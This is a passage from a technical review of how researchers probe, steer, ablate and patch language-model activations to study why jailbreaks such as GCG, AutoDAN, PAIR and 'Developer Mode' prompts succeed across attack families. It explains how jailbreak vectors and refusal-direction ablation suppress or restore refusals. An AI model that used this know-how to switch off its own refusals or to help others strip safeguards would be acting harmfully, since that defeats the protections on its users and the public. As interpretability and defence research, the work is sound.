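| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.809, 24.2% | 0.891, 31.0% | 0.851, 16.8% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 0.828, 4.9% | 0.932, 14.9% | 0.832, 2.2% |
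| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.983, 77.7% | 0.987, 60.8% | 0.980, 21.0% |

On WildJailbreak, Gemma's probe scores most jailbreaks above most benign prompts, but over 90% of the jailbreaks score below the top 1% of benign prompts. AUROC doesn't show this because it averages over all pairs of jailbreak and benign prompts. David and Fomin warn that scores from different held-out runs have different offsets, so they put more weight on changes in AUROC than on its absolute values.

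These results are consistent with Kirch and colleagues' findings, because a signal for malicious prompts can transfer well between datasets even if no signal that separates successful attacks from failed ones does.

### Threshold failure and ranking failure

AUROC depends only on how the probe's scores rank, so it can stay high while accuracy falls. This happens when a held-out family's scores shift relative to the probe's cut-off, as with attacks A and B in the invented examples below. The probe in these examples learned a cut-off of 0.5 on other attacks and predicts success for scores above it.

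| Held-out family | Scores of successes | Scores of failures | Accuracy at 0.5 | AUROC | Best accuracy with another cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted, few successes | 0.95, 0.90 | eight between 0.55 and 0.85 | 20% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Shifted, balanced | 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.89, 0.40 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 | 40% | 0.80 | 90% |
| Reversed | 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60, 0.35 | 20% | 0.12 | 50% |

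In the first family, the probe ranks every success above every failure, but all the scores lie above the cut-off, so it predicts that all ten prompts will succeed when only two do. Accuracy is the same in the third family, but there the successes mostly score below the failures, and no cut-off does better than predicting one outcome for every prompt. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.88, but the researcher needs labels from the held-out family to know that.

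A balanced test set limits how much a bad cut-off can explain. If all the scores fall on one side, accuracy is exactly 50%. To go lower, the probe must place a larger share of failures than of successes above the cut-off. Let f and t be those two shares. Every failure above the cut-off outranks every success below it, so at least f(1 − t) of the pairs are in the wrong order. With accuracy a = (1 + t − f)/2 below one half, this gives

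$$\mathrm{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - f(1-t) \;\le\; 2a .$$

A held-out accuracy slightly below 50% doesn't by itself show that a probe has lost the ability to rank attempts. On a balanced set, a probe with 45% accuracy can still have an AUROC as high as 0.9. At 30% accuracy, the AUROC can be at most 0.6, and below 25% it must be under 0.5, which means the probe tends to rank attempts in the wrong order.

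Accuracy is even harder to interpret on datasets with a single class. At the usual cut-off, Fomin's probe on Llama 3.1 8B labelled only 42.8% of held-out HarmBench requests malicious. Every prompt in the set is malicious, so this figure is a detection rate and can't be compared with chance accuracy. A similar probe by David and Fomin, at the same layer of the same model, ranked HarmBench requests above benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.81.

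Luo and colleagues measured both kinds of failure for their harmfulness score. AUROC fell from 0.985 on the original test data to 0.850 on WildJailbreak. F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell much further, from 0.925 to 0.559. Changing only the cut-off, using some labelled WildJailbreak prompts, raised F1 to 0.664. Part of the loss came from a different mix of harmful and safe prompts. With both classes weighted equally, a cut-off chosen on the original data gave an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, close to the best possible 0.796.

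The AUROC of 0.220 for predicting success is below chance, with a 95% interval of 0.109 to 0.343, so the score tended to rank failed attacks above successful ones. On Llama, this reversal appeared for GCG (0.19) and AutoDAN (0.20), but PAIR was close to chance (0.48).

### Other reasons for failed transfer

Attacks differ in how often they succeed, so a probe can often predict success from the attack type alone. Suppose attack A succeeds on 90% of requests and attack B on 10%. A probe that only recognizes the attack, and predicts its usual outcome, is right 90% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of both. On a third attack, it has no basis for predicting the outcome. The fall in accuracy then looks like evidence of attack-specific mechanisms, although the probe never measured a mechanism. Reporting AUROC within each attack exposes this problem, because a probe that only recognizes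 attacks scores 0.5 there.

Low success rates also leave few positive cases. The best attack on Llama 3.2 3B succeeded on 14% of requests, or about 42 of 300. A balanced test with 42 successes and 42 failures has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points around 50%, so 45% accuracy is consistent with chance. Less successful attacks give even fewer cases.

The same shortage encourages overfitting. With a median success rate of 2% and a maximum of 14%, the 35 attacks produced at most about 850 successes on that model. If the researchers balanced the data by discarding failures, at most about 1,700 prompts remained, while each activation contains 3,072 numbers. With more dimensions than training prompts, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels exactly. High accuracy on new prompts from attacks seen in training shows that the probes learned more than noise, but they may still have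 relied on details specific to those attacks.

Probes that perform equally well on familiar data can transfer very differently. Luo and colleagues compared three kinds of classifier on the same features. All three separated harmful from safe prompts with an AUROC near 0.98 on the original data. On translated, encoded and otherwise altered prompts, the average AUROC was 0.55 for logistic regression, 0.64 for another linear method and 0.75 for an ensemble of decision trees. Testing only logistic regression would have suggested that almost nothing transferred.

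Transfer also depends on where the activation is read. David and Fomin computed a direction from all but one source of attacks by subtracting the mean activation of benign prompts from that of malicious ones, then tested it on the remaining source. On Gemma this gave an AUROC of 0.74. When they appended a short sentence after the user's text and read the activation at its end, the AUROC rose to about 0.93. The mean cosine similarity between the directions from different sources was 0.18 without the sentence and 0.90 with one that asked the model to classify the input. The attacks were the same in each case, so the poor transfer without the added sentence did not mean that they had nothing in common.

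### Successful transfer without a shared mechanism

Good transfer can also mislead, because the attack families may share a cue unrelated to how they work. For example, they may all succeed mostly on mild requests. One check is to train a second probe on activations from the plain requests, labeled by whether their jailbroken versions succeeded. If it predicts success as well as the original probe, the jailbreak's effect on the activations adds nothing to the prediction.

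With the other two labels, a probe is more obviously at risk of responding to surface cues such as trigger words or formatting. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, using Base64 and two simple letter ciphers, their score separated these prompts from ordinary safe ones with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. When they encoded both classes, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. The score had detected the encoding, so the first result does not show successful transfer to ciphers.

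*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a similar check with two harmless datasets. A probe at an early layer distinguished the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.866, but harmful from benign prompts within a single benchmark with an AUROC of only 0.643, so it was mainly detecting which dataset a prompt came from. A probe at a middle layer was better at distinguishing harmful from benign prompts, at 0.933, but still distinguished the harmless datasets at 0.792.

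### Ceilings, control tasks and recalibration

The within-family result on the diagonal of the matrix serves as a ceiling. The share of it that survives transfer is

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{transfer}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} - 0.5}.$$

A transfer AUROC of 0.60 retains a quarter of the above-chance performance when the ceiling is 0.90, but two thirds when the ceiling is 0.65. The transfer and ceiling probes should have the same number of training examples, since a ceiling probe trained on 40 successes gives an artificially low ceiling for a transfer probe trained on 800. Luo and colleagues trained a readout on success itself, and its AUROC was 0.875 on held-out wrapper families, compared with 0.930 when training included every family.

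Control tasks measure how well a probe can score without the information of interest. The simplest one retrains the probe on shuffled success labels. In Luo and colleagues' data, which had 27 successes, shuffled labels gave a mean AUROC of 0.497 with a spread of 0.072, so a single AUROC of 0.6 would be weak evidence that a probe had learned to predict success.

A more specific control is to give each request a random label that stays the same under every attack. If a probe trained on some attacks predicts these labels on a held-out attack, it has learned to recognize the requests. To test for the other shortcut, recognizing the attack, all requests under the same attack are given the same random label. A probe can then reach high accuracy on the attacks used in training, but its accuracy on new ones should be at chance.

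Recalibration separates a bad cut-off from a bad ranking. The researcher keeps the trained probe, takes a small labelled sample from the target family and fits

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha s+\beta)}},$$

where s is the probe's score. Changing β moves the cut-off, and α stretches or compresses the scores. If accuracy on the remaining target prompts rises close to the ceiling with α above zero, the ranking had transferred and only the cut-off was wrong. An α near zero means that the score carries almost no information about the target family. A clearly negative α means that the ranking is reversed, so the same direction separates successes from failures in both families, but with the opposite sign. Probes can therefore fail on a new family because the relevant direction is missing or because it has changed sign, and these two outcomes call for different explanations of how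 the attacks differ.

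## Steering and ablation across attack families

A probe shows what a researcher can read from activations, but the model itself may not use that information. To find out, researchers change the activations while the model runs and record how its answers change. Steering adds a multiple of a vector v to the activations at a chosen layer,

$$x' = x + \alpha v,$$

and a negative α subtracts it. Directional ablation, by contrast, removes only the part of each activation that lies along one direction, replacing x with x − r̂r̂ᵀx.

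*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) follows the common practice of applying steering and ablation at every token, with ablation at all layers and steering at only one.

Steering moves every activation by the same amount. Suppose one activation has a component of 3 along a direction and another has a component of 0. Subtracting a vector of length 5 along that direction changes these components to −2 and −5, which the model may never produce by itself. Ablation sets both to 0, so it changes only the first. But ablation also disturbs harmless prompts if their normal component is, say, 2 rather than 0.

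### Subtracting one attack's vector under another attack

In the cross-family test, the researcher gives the model a prompt that uses attack i and subtracts the jailbreak vector of attack j from the model's activations. If the model then refuses, j's vector has reversed attack i. For each attack type, Ball and colleagues used 20 successful examples that they had not used to build its vector, so the attack success rate (ASR) before steering was 100%. They subtracted each vector (α = −1) at every token in a middle layer. They scaled all the vectors to the same length so that length would not affect the comparison, and included a random vector of that length as a control.

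The table gives the average percentage of attacks that still succeeded. The residual vectors are jailbreak vectors with the harmfulness direction projected out.

| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Residual vectors | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
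| Llama 3 8B | 2.5 | 18.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.1 | 35.4 | 57.2 |

The first four models each had 240 to 280 test prompts. The Llama models resisted most attacks, so their figures come from two or three attack types and 37 to 50 prompts. For Llama 3 8B, the paper's summary gives 35.4% for the residual vectors, the same figure as for Llama 3.2 3B, but the detailed results average 18.8%.

Transfer was strong even between attacks that look nothing alike. In both Vicuna models, subtracting the vector derived from GCG's unreadable suffixes stopped every example of all thirteen attacks. Where transfer was weaker, it often worked better in one direction than the other. In Vicuna 13B, subtracting the vector derived from prompts that ask for a titled Wikipedia article left 35% of AIM role-play attempts successful, while subtracting AIM's vector stopped every Wikipedia attempt.

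The random vector stopped between 29% and 43% of the attacks in the four main models, so some successful jailbreaks are easy to disrupt. It sometimes stopped an attack without causing a refusal. On one attack in Vicuna 13B, the ASR fell to zero because the model produced only a line break. Ball and colleagues observed that random vectors sometimes led to answers that no longer addressed the question, while most jailbreak vectors led to direct refusals.

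A random vector is a fairly weak control because it mostly points in directions along which activations hardly vary. The Italian and happiness vectors would have been stronger controls, since they come from real differences between prompts. Ball and colleagues compared these vectors' cosine similarities with those of the attack vectors but reported no results from steering with the Italian and happiness vectors.

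A test in the other direction added jailbreak vectors while the models read 70 plain requests. Depending on the vector and the model, 27% to 93% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0% to 19% with a random vector. The vectors therefore affect refusal in both directions, which similar prompt formats alone would not explain.

### Results at other layers

On Qwen, Ball and colleagues repeated the test with vectors from other layers. At layers 15 and 25, between 0.4% and 28% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the vector. At layer 4, 62% to 74% succeeded, close to the 77% with the random vector. At layer 40, 25% to 43% succeeded, but many outputs were a single repeated token, so the lower success rate is not good evidence of refusal.

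The layer 4 result could reflect a strong effect of each vector on its own attack or a slight effect on all twelve attacks. Each figure averages over the twelve, including the vector's own. If every vector completely reversed its own attack and did no better than the random vector on the other eleven, the average would be 77 × 11/12, or about 70%. The observed average is 69%. That pattern would fit the two constructed attacks described earlier, which have separate causes at an early layer and a common effect at a late one. But a slight effect on all twelve attacks would give the same average. Telling the two apart requires layer 4 results for each pair of attacks, and Ball and colleagues published pairwise results only for the middle layers.

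### Steering without the harmfulness direction

Ball and colleagues tested whether a loss of perceived harmfulness explains the transfer by subtracting the residual vectors instead. These were much less effective in every model except MPT, and Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing perceived harmfulness is a central mechanism that most of the attacks share, though not the only one. A residual vector is shorter than the original, which could weaken its effect, so researchers need to rescale it before comparing the two.

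The averages hide large differences between attacks. In Vicuna 13B, the residual vector from an attack built on JSON examples left 71% of attempts successful, no better than the random vector, while the vector from an attack that bans punctuation and long words left only 10%. In Qwen, the residual vector from the titled Wikipedia attack left 85%, compared with 61% for the random vector. The harmfulness component therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect of some vectors and much less of the effect of others.

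MPT's jailbreak vectors did not clearly oppose the harmfulness direction, so projecting that direction out removed little. Attacks on MPT may work in some other way, or the direction may be poorly estimated for that model. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In Ball and colleagues' published examples of adding the direction to harmless questions, the other three main models refused, but MPT gave a brief disclaimer and then answered.

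### A general push towards refusal

The residual result also fits a less interesting explanation. Subtracting a vector that opposes harmfulness will push any prompt towards refusal, so it could stop every attack without revealing why any of them worked.

Suppose a model refuses when a score u·x is above 6, where x is the model's activation and u is a direction in activation space. A plain harmful request scores 10. Attack A lowers the score to 2 and attack B lowers it to 3, for unrelated reasons. Subtracting A's vector raises the score of any prompt by 8, so A returns to 10, B rises to 11, and the model refuses both. A harmless question that scored 0 now scores 8, so the model refuses it too. Transfer between A and B is complete, although the attacks share only a low final score.

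Other work suggests that steering vectors often have such side effects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) audits vectors made by contrastive activation addition, the method Ball and colleagues used. The vectors reliably changed jailbreak success rates, largely by interfering with refusal, and made models refuse benign prompts more often. Removing the refusal component from the vectors reduced the disturbance but did not restore the original level of safety.

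A general push towards refusal could also explain transfer between topics. In their study of vision-language models, Wei and colleagues computed a jailbreak direction from each of five harm categories, using 50 jailbreaks and 50 refusals, and used it to defend against attacks in the other four. Each direction substantially reduced the ASR. The directions separate answered inputs from refused ones, so steering with them may make the model more likely to refuse whatever the topic.

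### Controls for the general push

The simplest control, which Ball and colleagues did not run, is to subtract the jailbreak vector while the model reads harmless prompts. If the model keeps answering them, that is good evidence against a general push toward refusal, provided some are prompts the model comes close to refusing. XSTest questions, or harmless requests in the attack's own wrapper, are better for this than ordinary questions.

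Refusals of harmless prompts are harder to interpret. In the earlier constructed model, refusal is r = h(1 − b), where attack A erases the harmfulness signal h and attack B adds a block b. Subtracting A's early vector exactly reverses attack A, but on a harmless prompt it also raises h from 0 to 1, so the model refuses. Subtracting B's vector there changes nothing, because h is still 0. A test on harmless prompts can therefore make a correct account of attack A look like a general push toward refusal.

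Ball and colleagues tested the steered models' general capabilities on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Accuracy fell by at most 2.8 percentage points in the Vicuna models and MPT, by up to 5 in the Llama models and by 16 in Qwen. Steering also stopped nearly every attack in Qwen, perhaps partly because it was strong enough to disrupt the model generally. The researchers expect that tuning the steering layer and strength would reduce the damage.

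**Dose curves.** A single value of α can make very different vectors look equally effective, because all of them may be far stronger than necessary. Researchers can instead increase the dose gradually and record the value at which half of an attack's successes turn into refusals. Under a general push, this value has a simple form. If attack i leaves the score d_i below the threshold and one unit of vector j raises it by p_j, the required dose is

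$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{d_i}{p_j}.$$

With d_A = 4, d_B = 8, p_A = 4 and p_B = 2, the doses are as follows.

| | A's vector | B's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 | 2 |
| Attack B | 2 | 4 |

B's vector takes twice the dose of A's to reverse either attack. If B's vector reversed attack B at a dose of 1 but still took a dose of 2 to reverse attack A, a general push could not explain this, and the vector would have to contain something specific to B. Real models do not respond this neatly, particularly at high doses, so researchers should look for large departures from constant ratios.

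A jailbreak vector can also be compared with a refusal direction computed from plain harmful and harmless prompts, with no jailbreaks among them. One fair way to compare them is to choose steering strengths at which each makes the model refuse, say, 5% of harmless questions, and then count how many attacks each one stops. If the jailbreak vector does no better, it is probably acting as a refusal vector. A related test projects the refusal direction out of the jailbreak vector, as Ball and colleagues did with harmfulness.

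The double dissociation control needs two interventions, one that reverses attack A but leaves B working and another that does the opposite. Finding only the first would show little, because A may be easier to reverse. In the dose table, B always needs twice the dose that A does, so any dose that reverses B also reverses A, and changing the dose of a single intervention cannot produce a double dissociation.

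Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, applied this design to two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, which normally refuses both harmful requests and questions about itself, such as what its system prompt says. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, to switch off 250 features associated with each kind of refusal.

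| Features switched off | Refusal of harmful requests (%) | Refusal of questions about itself (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Associated with harmful requests | 55 | 100 |
| Associated with self-reference | 95 | 35 |

Switching off random features changed nothing. One half of the apparent double dissociation depends on how Khindkar and Povarova measured refusal. Their percentages come from a classifier that looks for typical refusal phrases. When a language model graded compliance from 0 to 5, the self-reference features had an effect of only 0.20 (95% interval −0.15 to 0.55). Most of the lost refusals had become deflections. The evaluation also used only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind.

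The separation weakened later, at layer 31, where switching off the features for harmful requests also raised compliance on questions about the model itself, by 0.65. Khindkar and Povarova take the different layer profiles as evidence for two separate circuits. The late overlap would also be consistent with two separate detectors that feed a common refusal stage.

Their dose curve shows why the wording of refusals matters too. They added increasing amounts of a direction for harmful requests to the activations on questions about the model itself, which the model was already refusing. Words about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 for random directions of the same size. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, so counting refusals alone would have missed most of the change.

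### Many directions, one effect

A steering effect that passes these controls still isn't enough to determine what a vector represents. If only the direction u affects refusal, adding a component perpendicular to u to a vector doesn't change the result. With u = (1, 0), the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 3) have the same effect on refusal, but their cosine similarity is only 0.32. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of equivalence for five traits in two models, where steering worked as intended but geometrically distinct vectors had the same behavioural effects.

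Wollschläger and colleagues looked for such alternatives directly. They used optimization to find directions that control refusal, with two requirements. The chance of refusal should rise steadily with the dose, and ablation should suppress refusal of harmful requests while leaving answers to harmless ones intact. They found whole regions of such directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Each region is a cone, the set of all combinations

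$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

of perpendicular vectors b, excluding zero. Every model had cones of up to five dimensions, although more of the sampled directions were weak as the dimension grew, especially in smaller models. Two directions can thus have a cosine similarity of 0 and still both control refusal. A low cosine between jailbreak vectors is therefore weak evidence that they affect refusal differently.

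Perpendicular directions may also interact. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the standard one, and ablating either reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Let abl(μ) mark the activations when direction μ is ablated. Two directions λ and μ are independent if, at every layer l considered,

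$$\cos\big(x^{(l)},\lambda\big)=\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\mu)},\lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)},\mu\big)=\cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\lambda)},\mu\big).$$

They found several directions that nearly satisfied this criterion and still affected refusal. Researchers could apply it to jailbreak vectors by testing whether removing one attack's direction changes how strongly another's appears in later layers. Cosine similarity at one layer cannot measure this interaction.

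A direction found by optimization might be one that no prompt ever affects. To check, Wollschläger and colleagues optimized suffixes to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes suppressed it, and 36% of them succeeded as jailbreaks. This shows that prompts can affect the direction, but not that ordinary attacks work by suppressing it. Wollschläger and colleagues also optimized all of the directions towards the same target answers, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

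The closest parallel to the jailbreak results is a study of different reasons for refusing. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed eleven refusal directions from prompts that a model should decline for reasons such as harm, missing information or lack of ability. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. They then added each direction while the model read 100 prompts that it should decline and 100 benign ones. Without steering, the model refused half of each group. When any of the eleven directions was added, Gemma refused at least 92% of the first group and 93% of the second. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B gave broadly similar results, with weaker effects for the direction based on incomplete requests.

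The combination of moderate cosines and a common steering effect resembles what Ball and colleagues found for jailbreaks. But a request for a weapon and a question with a missing detail warrant refusal for quite different reasons, so a cosine near 0.5 with good transfer is compatible with different upstream causes. The comparison is also limited because most of the eleven directions share a pool of benign prompts as their baseline, which can raise the cosines. In addition, the reported steering doses produce nearly the maximum effect, where differences between directions tend to disappear.

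Joad and colleagues attribute the common effect to a core of sparse-autoencoder features that recur across kinds of refusal. Each kind also has its own features, which mainly influence how the model refuses. For example, some directions made it stress that it isn't human, and others made it cite safety or the law. Two jailbreak vectors with a cosine of 0.5 could share one component and be otherwise unrelated. Each could then have a cosine of about 0.71 with that component. The shared component could account for all of the steering transfer, while the rest of each vector held what was distinctive about the attack.

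Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are needed to control refusal. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number t of directions that controls it reliably. Control should improve as directions are added up to t and barely improve after that. For k directions, stacked as the rows of a matrix V, they steer and ablate by

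$$x' = x + V^{\top}\alpha, \qquad x' = (I-P)\,x, \quad P = V^{\top}(VV^{\top})^{\dagger}V,$$

where α now holds one dose per direction, I is the identity matrix and † marks a generalized inverse. A steered answer counts as a success only if it is also coherent, which keeps broken output from passing as control.

In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, one dimension was enough to control refusals that come from safety training. All three methods of extracting the direction worked in Qwen, but the PCA-based method failed in Llama, possibly because PCA centres the data and so discards the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts. When the models were instructed to refuse harmless questions, even five dimensions failed to control the refusals, and the directions for safety refusals had little effect on them.

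Steering along one direction may be enough to control refusal even if other directions would also work. Restoring refusal this way is therefore weak evidence of how many mechanisms produced the jailbreaks. Graders should also distinguish safety refusals from other kinds, since Wang and colleagues found that the two respond to different interventions.

Cosine similarity and steering results are most useful when read together. The table gives the natural interpretation of each combination and the main alternative to rule out.

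| Cosine | Steering transfers? | Natural interpretation | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | The attacks share a component that affects refusal | The component is a general push towards refusal |
| Low | Yes | Different shifts affect refusal in a similar way | A small shared component does all the work |
| High | No | The shared component reflects something else, such as format | The dose was too small |
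| Low | No | The attacks work differently | The second attack has another route to success |

The last row applies only if each vector can at least reverse its own attack. Otherwise, the vectors may fail to transfer simply because they are poor.

### When ablation fails

Ablating a direction that matters for refusal can have no effect if the model has a redundant signal. Suppose two signals each equal 1 on a harmful request and 0 on a harmless one, and the model refuses when their sum is at least 1. Adding either signal to a harmless prompt causes refusal, but removing only one from a harmful prompt changes nothing because the other is enough. A successful attack has to suppress both. A researcher who ablates one signal on plain harmful requests and sees that the model still refuses might wrongly conclude that the attack does not work through that signal.

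Joad and colleagues found this asymmetry between adding and ablating directions. In Gemma, adding any of the eleven directions caused near-universal refusal, but ablating any one of them reversed at most 14.1% of refusals on a test set that mixed the categories. Ablating a single direction computed from all the categories together reversed 81.1%. The effects of ablating individual directions were less uniform in the other two models, ranging from 0.9% to 73.5% of refusals reversed in Qwen. The Gemma results are also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement elsewhere that ablating the main safety direction made safety refusals collapse, because ablating that direction reversed only 1.8% of refusals on the mixed set.

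A model may have a second route to refusal outside the activations that a researcher edits. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that one reasoning model's written reasoning also supports refusal and can partly counteract steering.

Ablating several directions together is one way to detect redundancy among them. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues found that the effect on refusal grew with each independent direction they removed, and that removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the standard direction. Removing several standard directions from different layers did not increase the effect in this way, which suggests that they were versions of the same signal. Removing more directions also removes more unrelated information, and Wang and colleagues found that ablating three or five directions in Qwen2.5 3B began to make answers incoherent.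 Researchers should therefore compare joint ablation with the removal of equally many control directions and count only coherent answers.

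## Patching activations and comparing model components

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations on one prompt with activations from another, whereas steering and ablation use a direction that researchers compute in advance. To study a jailbreak, researchers pair a plain request that the model refuses with a jailbroken version that succeeds. They copy a few activations from the plain run into the jailbroken run and check whether the model refuses. If it does, the attack depended on the changes that the patch undid. Copying activations from the jailbroken run into the plain run tests which changes are enough to stop the model from refusing.

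A patch has to be small to be informative. Copying the last template token's whole final activation from the plain run would reproduce the plain run's prediction for every attack, so the patch couldn't distinguish attack families. Researchers avoid this by patching a single attention head or a single direction in one token's activation.

Patching also requires pairing each token with one in the other prompt, but most tokens in a jailbreak have no obvious match in the plain request. LOCA, Kumar and Ahuja's method for explaining individual jailbreaks, therefore begins by matching tokens between the two prompts.

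### How LOCA searches for a small set of changes

LOCA matches the length of the plain request's instruction to the jailbreak's by repeating token activations to lengthen it or skipping some to shorten it. If the plain request has 10 tokens and the jailbreak has 100, each plain token is paired with about ten jailbreak tokens. LOCA matches the closing template tokens one to one.

This scheme pairs tokens by relative position, regardless of meaning. Kumar and Ahuja also tried matching instruction tokens at random, which worked about as well. They suggest that most tokens of the plain request carry similar safety information, so any of them can be used. If that is right, a patch mostly delivers a general signal that the request is harmful. The position LOCA selects would then show where the jailbroken run is sensitive to that signal, but not what the plain run computed at a corresponding position.

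LOCA makes its changes along the features of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \phi(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d .$$

Here φ is a non-linear function, and W and b are learned weights. Each feature has its own direction v in activation space, which the decoder W_d adds in proportion to the feature's strength. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. For a jailbreak activation h_j, its plain partner h_o and a feature direction v of length one, the patch is

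$$\tilde{h}_j = h_j - v v^{\top} h_j + v v^{\top} h_o .$$

After the patch, the component along v has its value from the plain run, and everything perpendicular to v is unchanged. This differs slightly from switching the feature on or off. When a dictionary has more features than the activation has dimensions, its directions can't all be perpendicular, so patching along one feature also shifts others.

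To measure progress, LOCA compares the model's predictions for the first token of the reply. With p_o for the plain run and p_j for the jailbroken one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j) = \sum_y p_o(y)\log\frac{p_o(y)}{p_j(y)} ,$$

which is zero when the predictions agree. Suppose the plain run gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and the jailbreak reverses them. The divergence is 1.76. A patch that brings the jailbroken run to 0.5 for each lowers it to 0.37.

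Trying every possible patch would take too long. The Llama dictionary has over 125,000 features, so a 600-token prompt offers more than 75 million combinations of token and feature. LOCA estimates the effect of each one from a gradient:

$$d(i,v) = \Big[\nabla_{h_{j,i}}\mathrm{KL}(p_o\,\|\,p_j)^{\top} v\Big]\Big[(h_{o,M(i)}-h_{j,i})^{\top} v\Big],$$

where M(i) is the plain token matched to jailbreak token i. The first factor is the rate at which the divergence changes along v, and the second is how far the patch would move the activation. LOCA applies the patch with the most negative product, reruns the model, recalculates all the estimates and repeats, up to 20 times. Across 28,000 patches on Llama, the estimated and actual changes had a correlation of 0.81. The estimates were least accurate at layer 3, the earliest layer tested.

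Recalculating after each patch matters because patches interact. On Gemma 2, a variant that ranked all the changes once and applied the top 20 did worse than the full method, and so did one that averaged the gradient over tokens. But recalculation still misses some interactions. In the constructed model described earlier, refusal is r = h(1 − b), and a prompt that combines both attacks has h = 0 and b = 1. The rate of change of r is 1 − b with respect to h and −h with respect to b, and both are zero for this prompt. A gradient therefore predicts no effect from either change, although making both would fully restore refusal.

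### Six changes on Llama, more elsewhere

Kumar and Ahuja took their prompts from Kirch and colleagues' collection of 35 attack methods. They held out a fifth of the collection for testing, then kept the prompt pairs in which a model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken version.

| Model | Eligible pairs | Where LOCA reliably succeeds | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
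| Llama 3.1 8B | 225 | from early layers | 6 to 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 334 | by layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 222 | by layer 22 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 438 | from layer 36 | 9 |

The headline average of six changes therefore applies only to Llama. The refusal rate reached 100% at layer 7 of Llama and at layer 38 of what must be Gemma 3 (written as Gemma 2 in the text, which has only 26 layers). Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted to this task, often failed even after 20 changes. The number of prompts behind these results is unclear. Kumar and Ahuja say they evaluated 140 of the Gemma 3 pairs, but they give 50 requests in the caption to the main comparison.

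At layer 3 of Llama, LOCA mostly selected instruction tokens. At layer 7 it had no strong preference, and by layer 15 it favoured tokens in the closing template. Gemma 2 showed a similar progression. The selections also shifted towards punctuation in later layers, but Kumar and Ahuja count every template token as punctuation, so the two trends overlap.

In Kumar and Ahuja's case study, an AutoDAN prompt told Llama to operate in "Developer Mode" and got it to explain how to acquire firearms illegally. Two patches at layer 11 were enough to make Llama refuse. One, at the word "assistant" in the closing template, strengthened a feature that is active after harmful chat requests. The other, at a punctuation mark in the prompt, weakened a feature that is active after requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the attack suppressed a signal of harm and made the request resemble harmless programming.

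At layer 3, it took five patches to cause a refusal on the same prompt, and they are much harder to interpret. One weakened a feature for generic text, another a feature for newsletters and website cookies, and two a feature for descriptions of chemical companies. The last strengthened a feature associated with harmless chat questions, which should have made refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread that feature. Causing a refusal is evidence that a patch matters, but not that researchers have labeled the feature correctly.

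The labels also depend on the dictionary. The Llama autoencoder was trained partly on chat data, while the Gemma autoencoders were trained on base-model activations on general text. Kumar and Ahuja found Llama's explanations considerably easier to interpret and attributed this to the training data. A comparison of two models could therefore show different "concepts" simply because their dictionaries differ.

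### Refusal judged by one token

In the main results, "refusal" means only that the patched model's first token matches the first token of its reply to the plain request. This measure is misleading when the jailbroken reply already starts with that token. One attack hides the request among several writing tasks and tells the model to begin with "I. Sonnet". Llama's refusals often begin with "I" too, so the reply counts as a refusal before LOCA changes anything. Some Developer Mode prompts cause the same problem by making the model refuse first and then answer.

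The first word was the same in 102 of 1,018 pairs on Llama and 82 of 1,504 on Gemma 2. These cases were concentrated in a few attack types, which is worse for comparing families than an even spread would be, because a family with many such prompts would seem to need very few changes.

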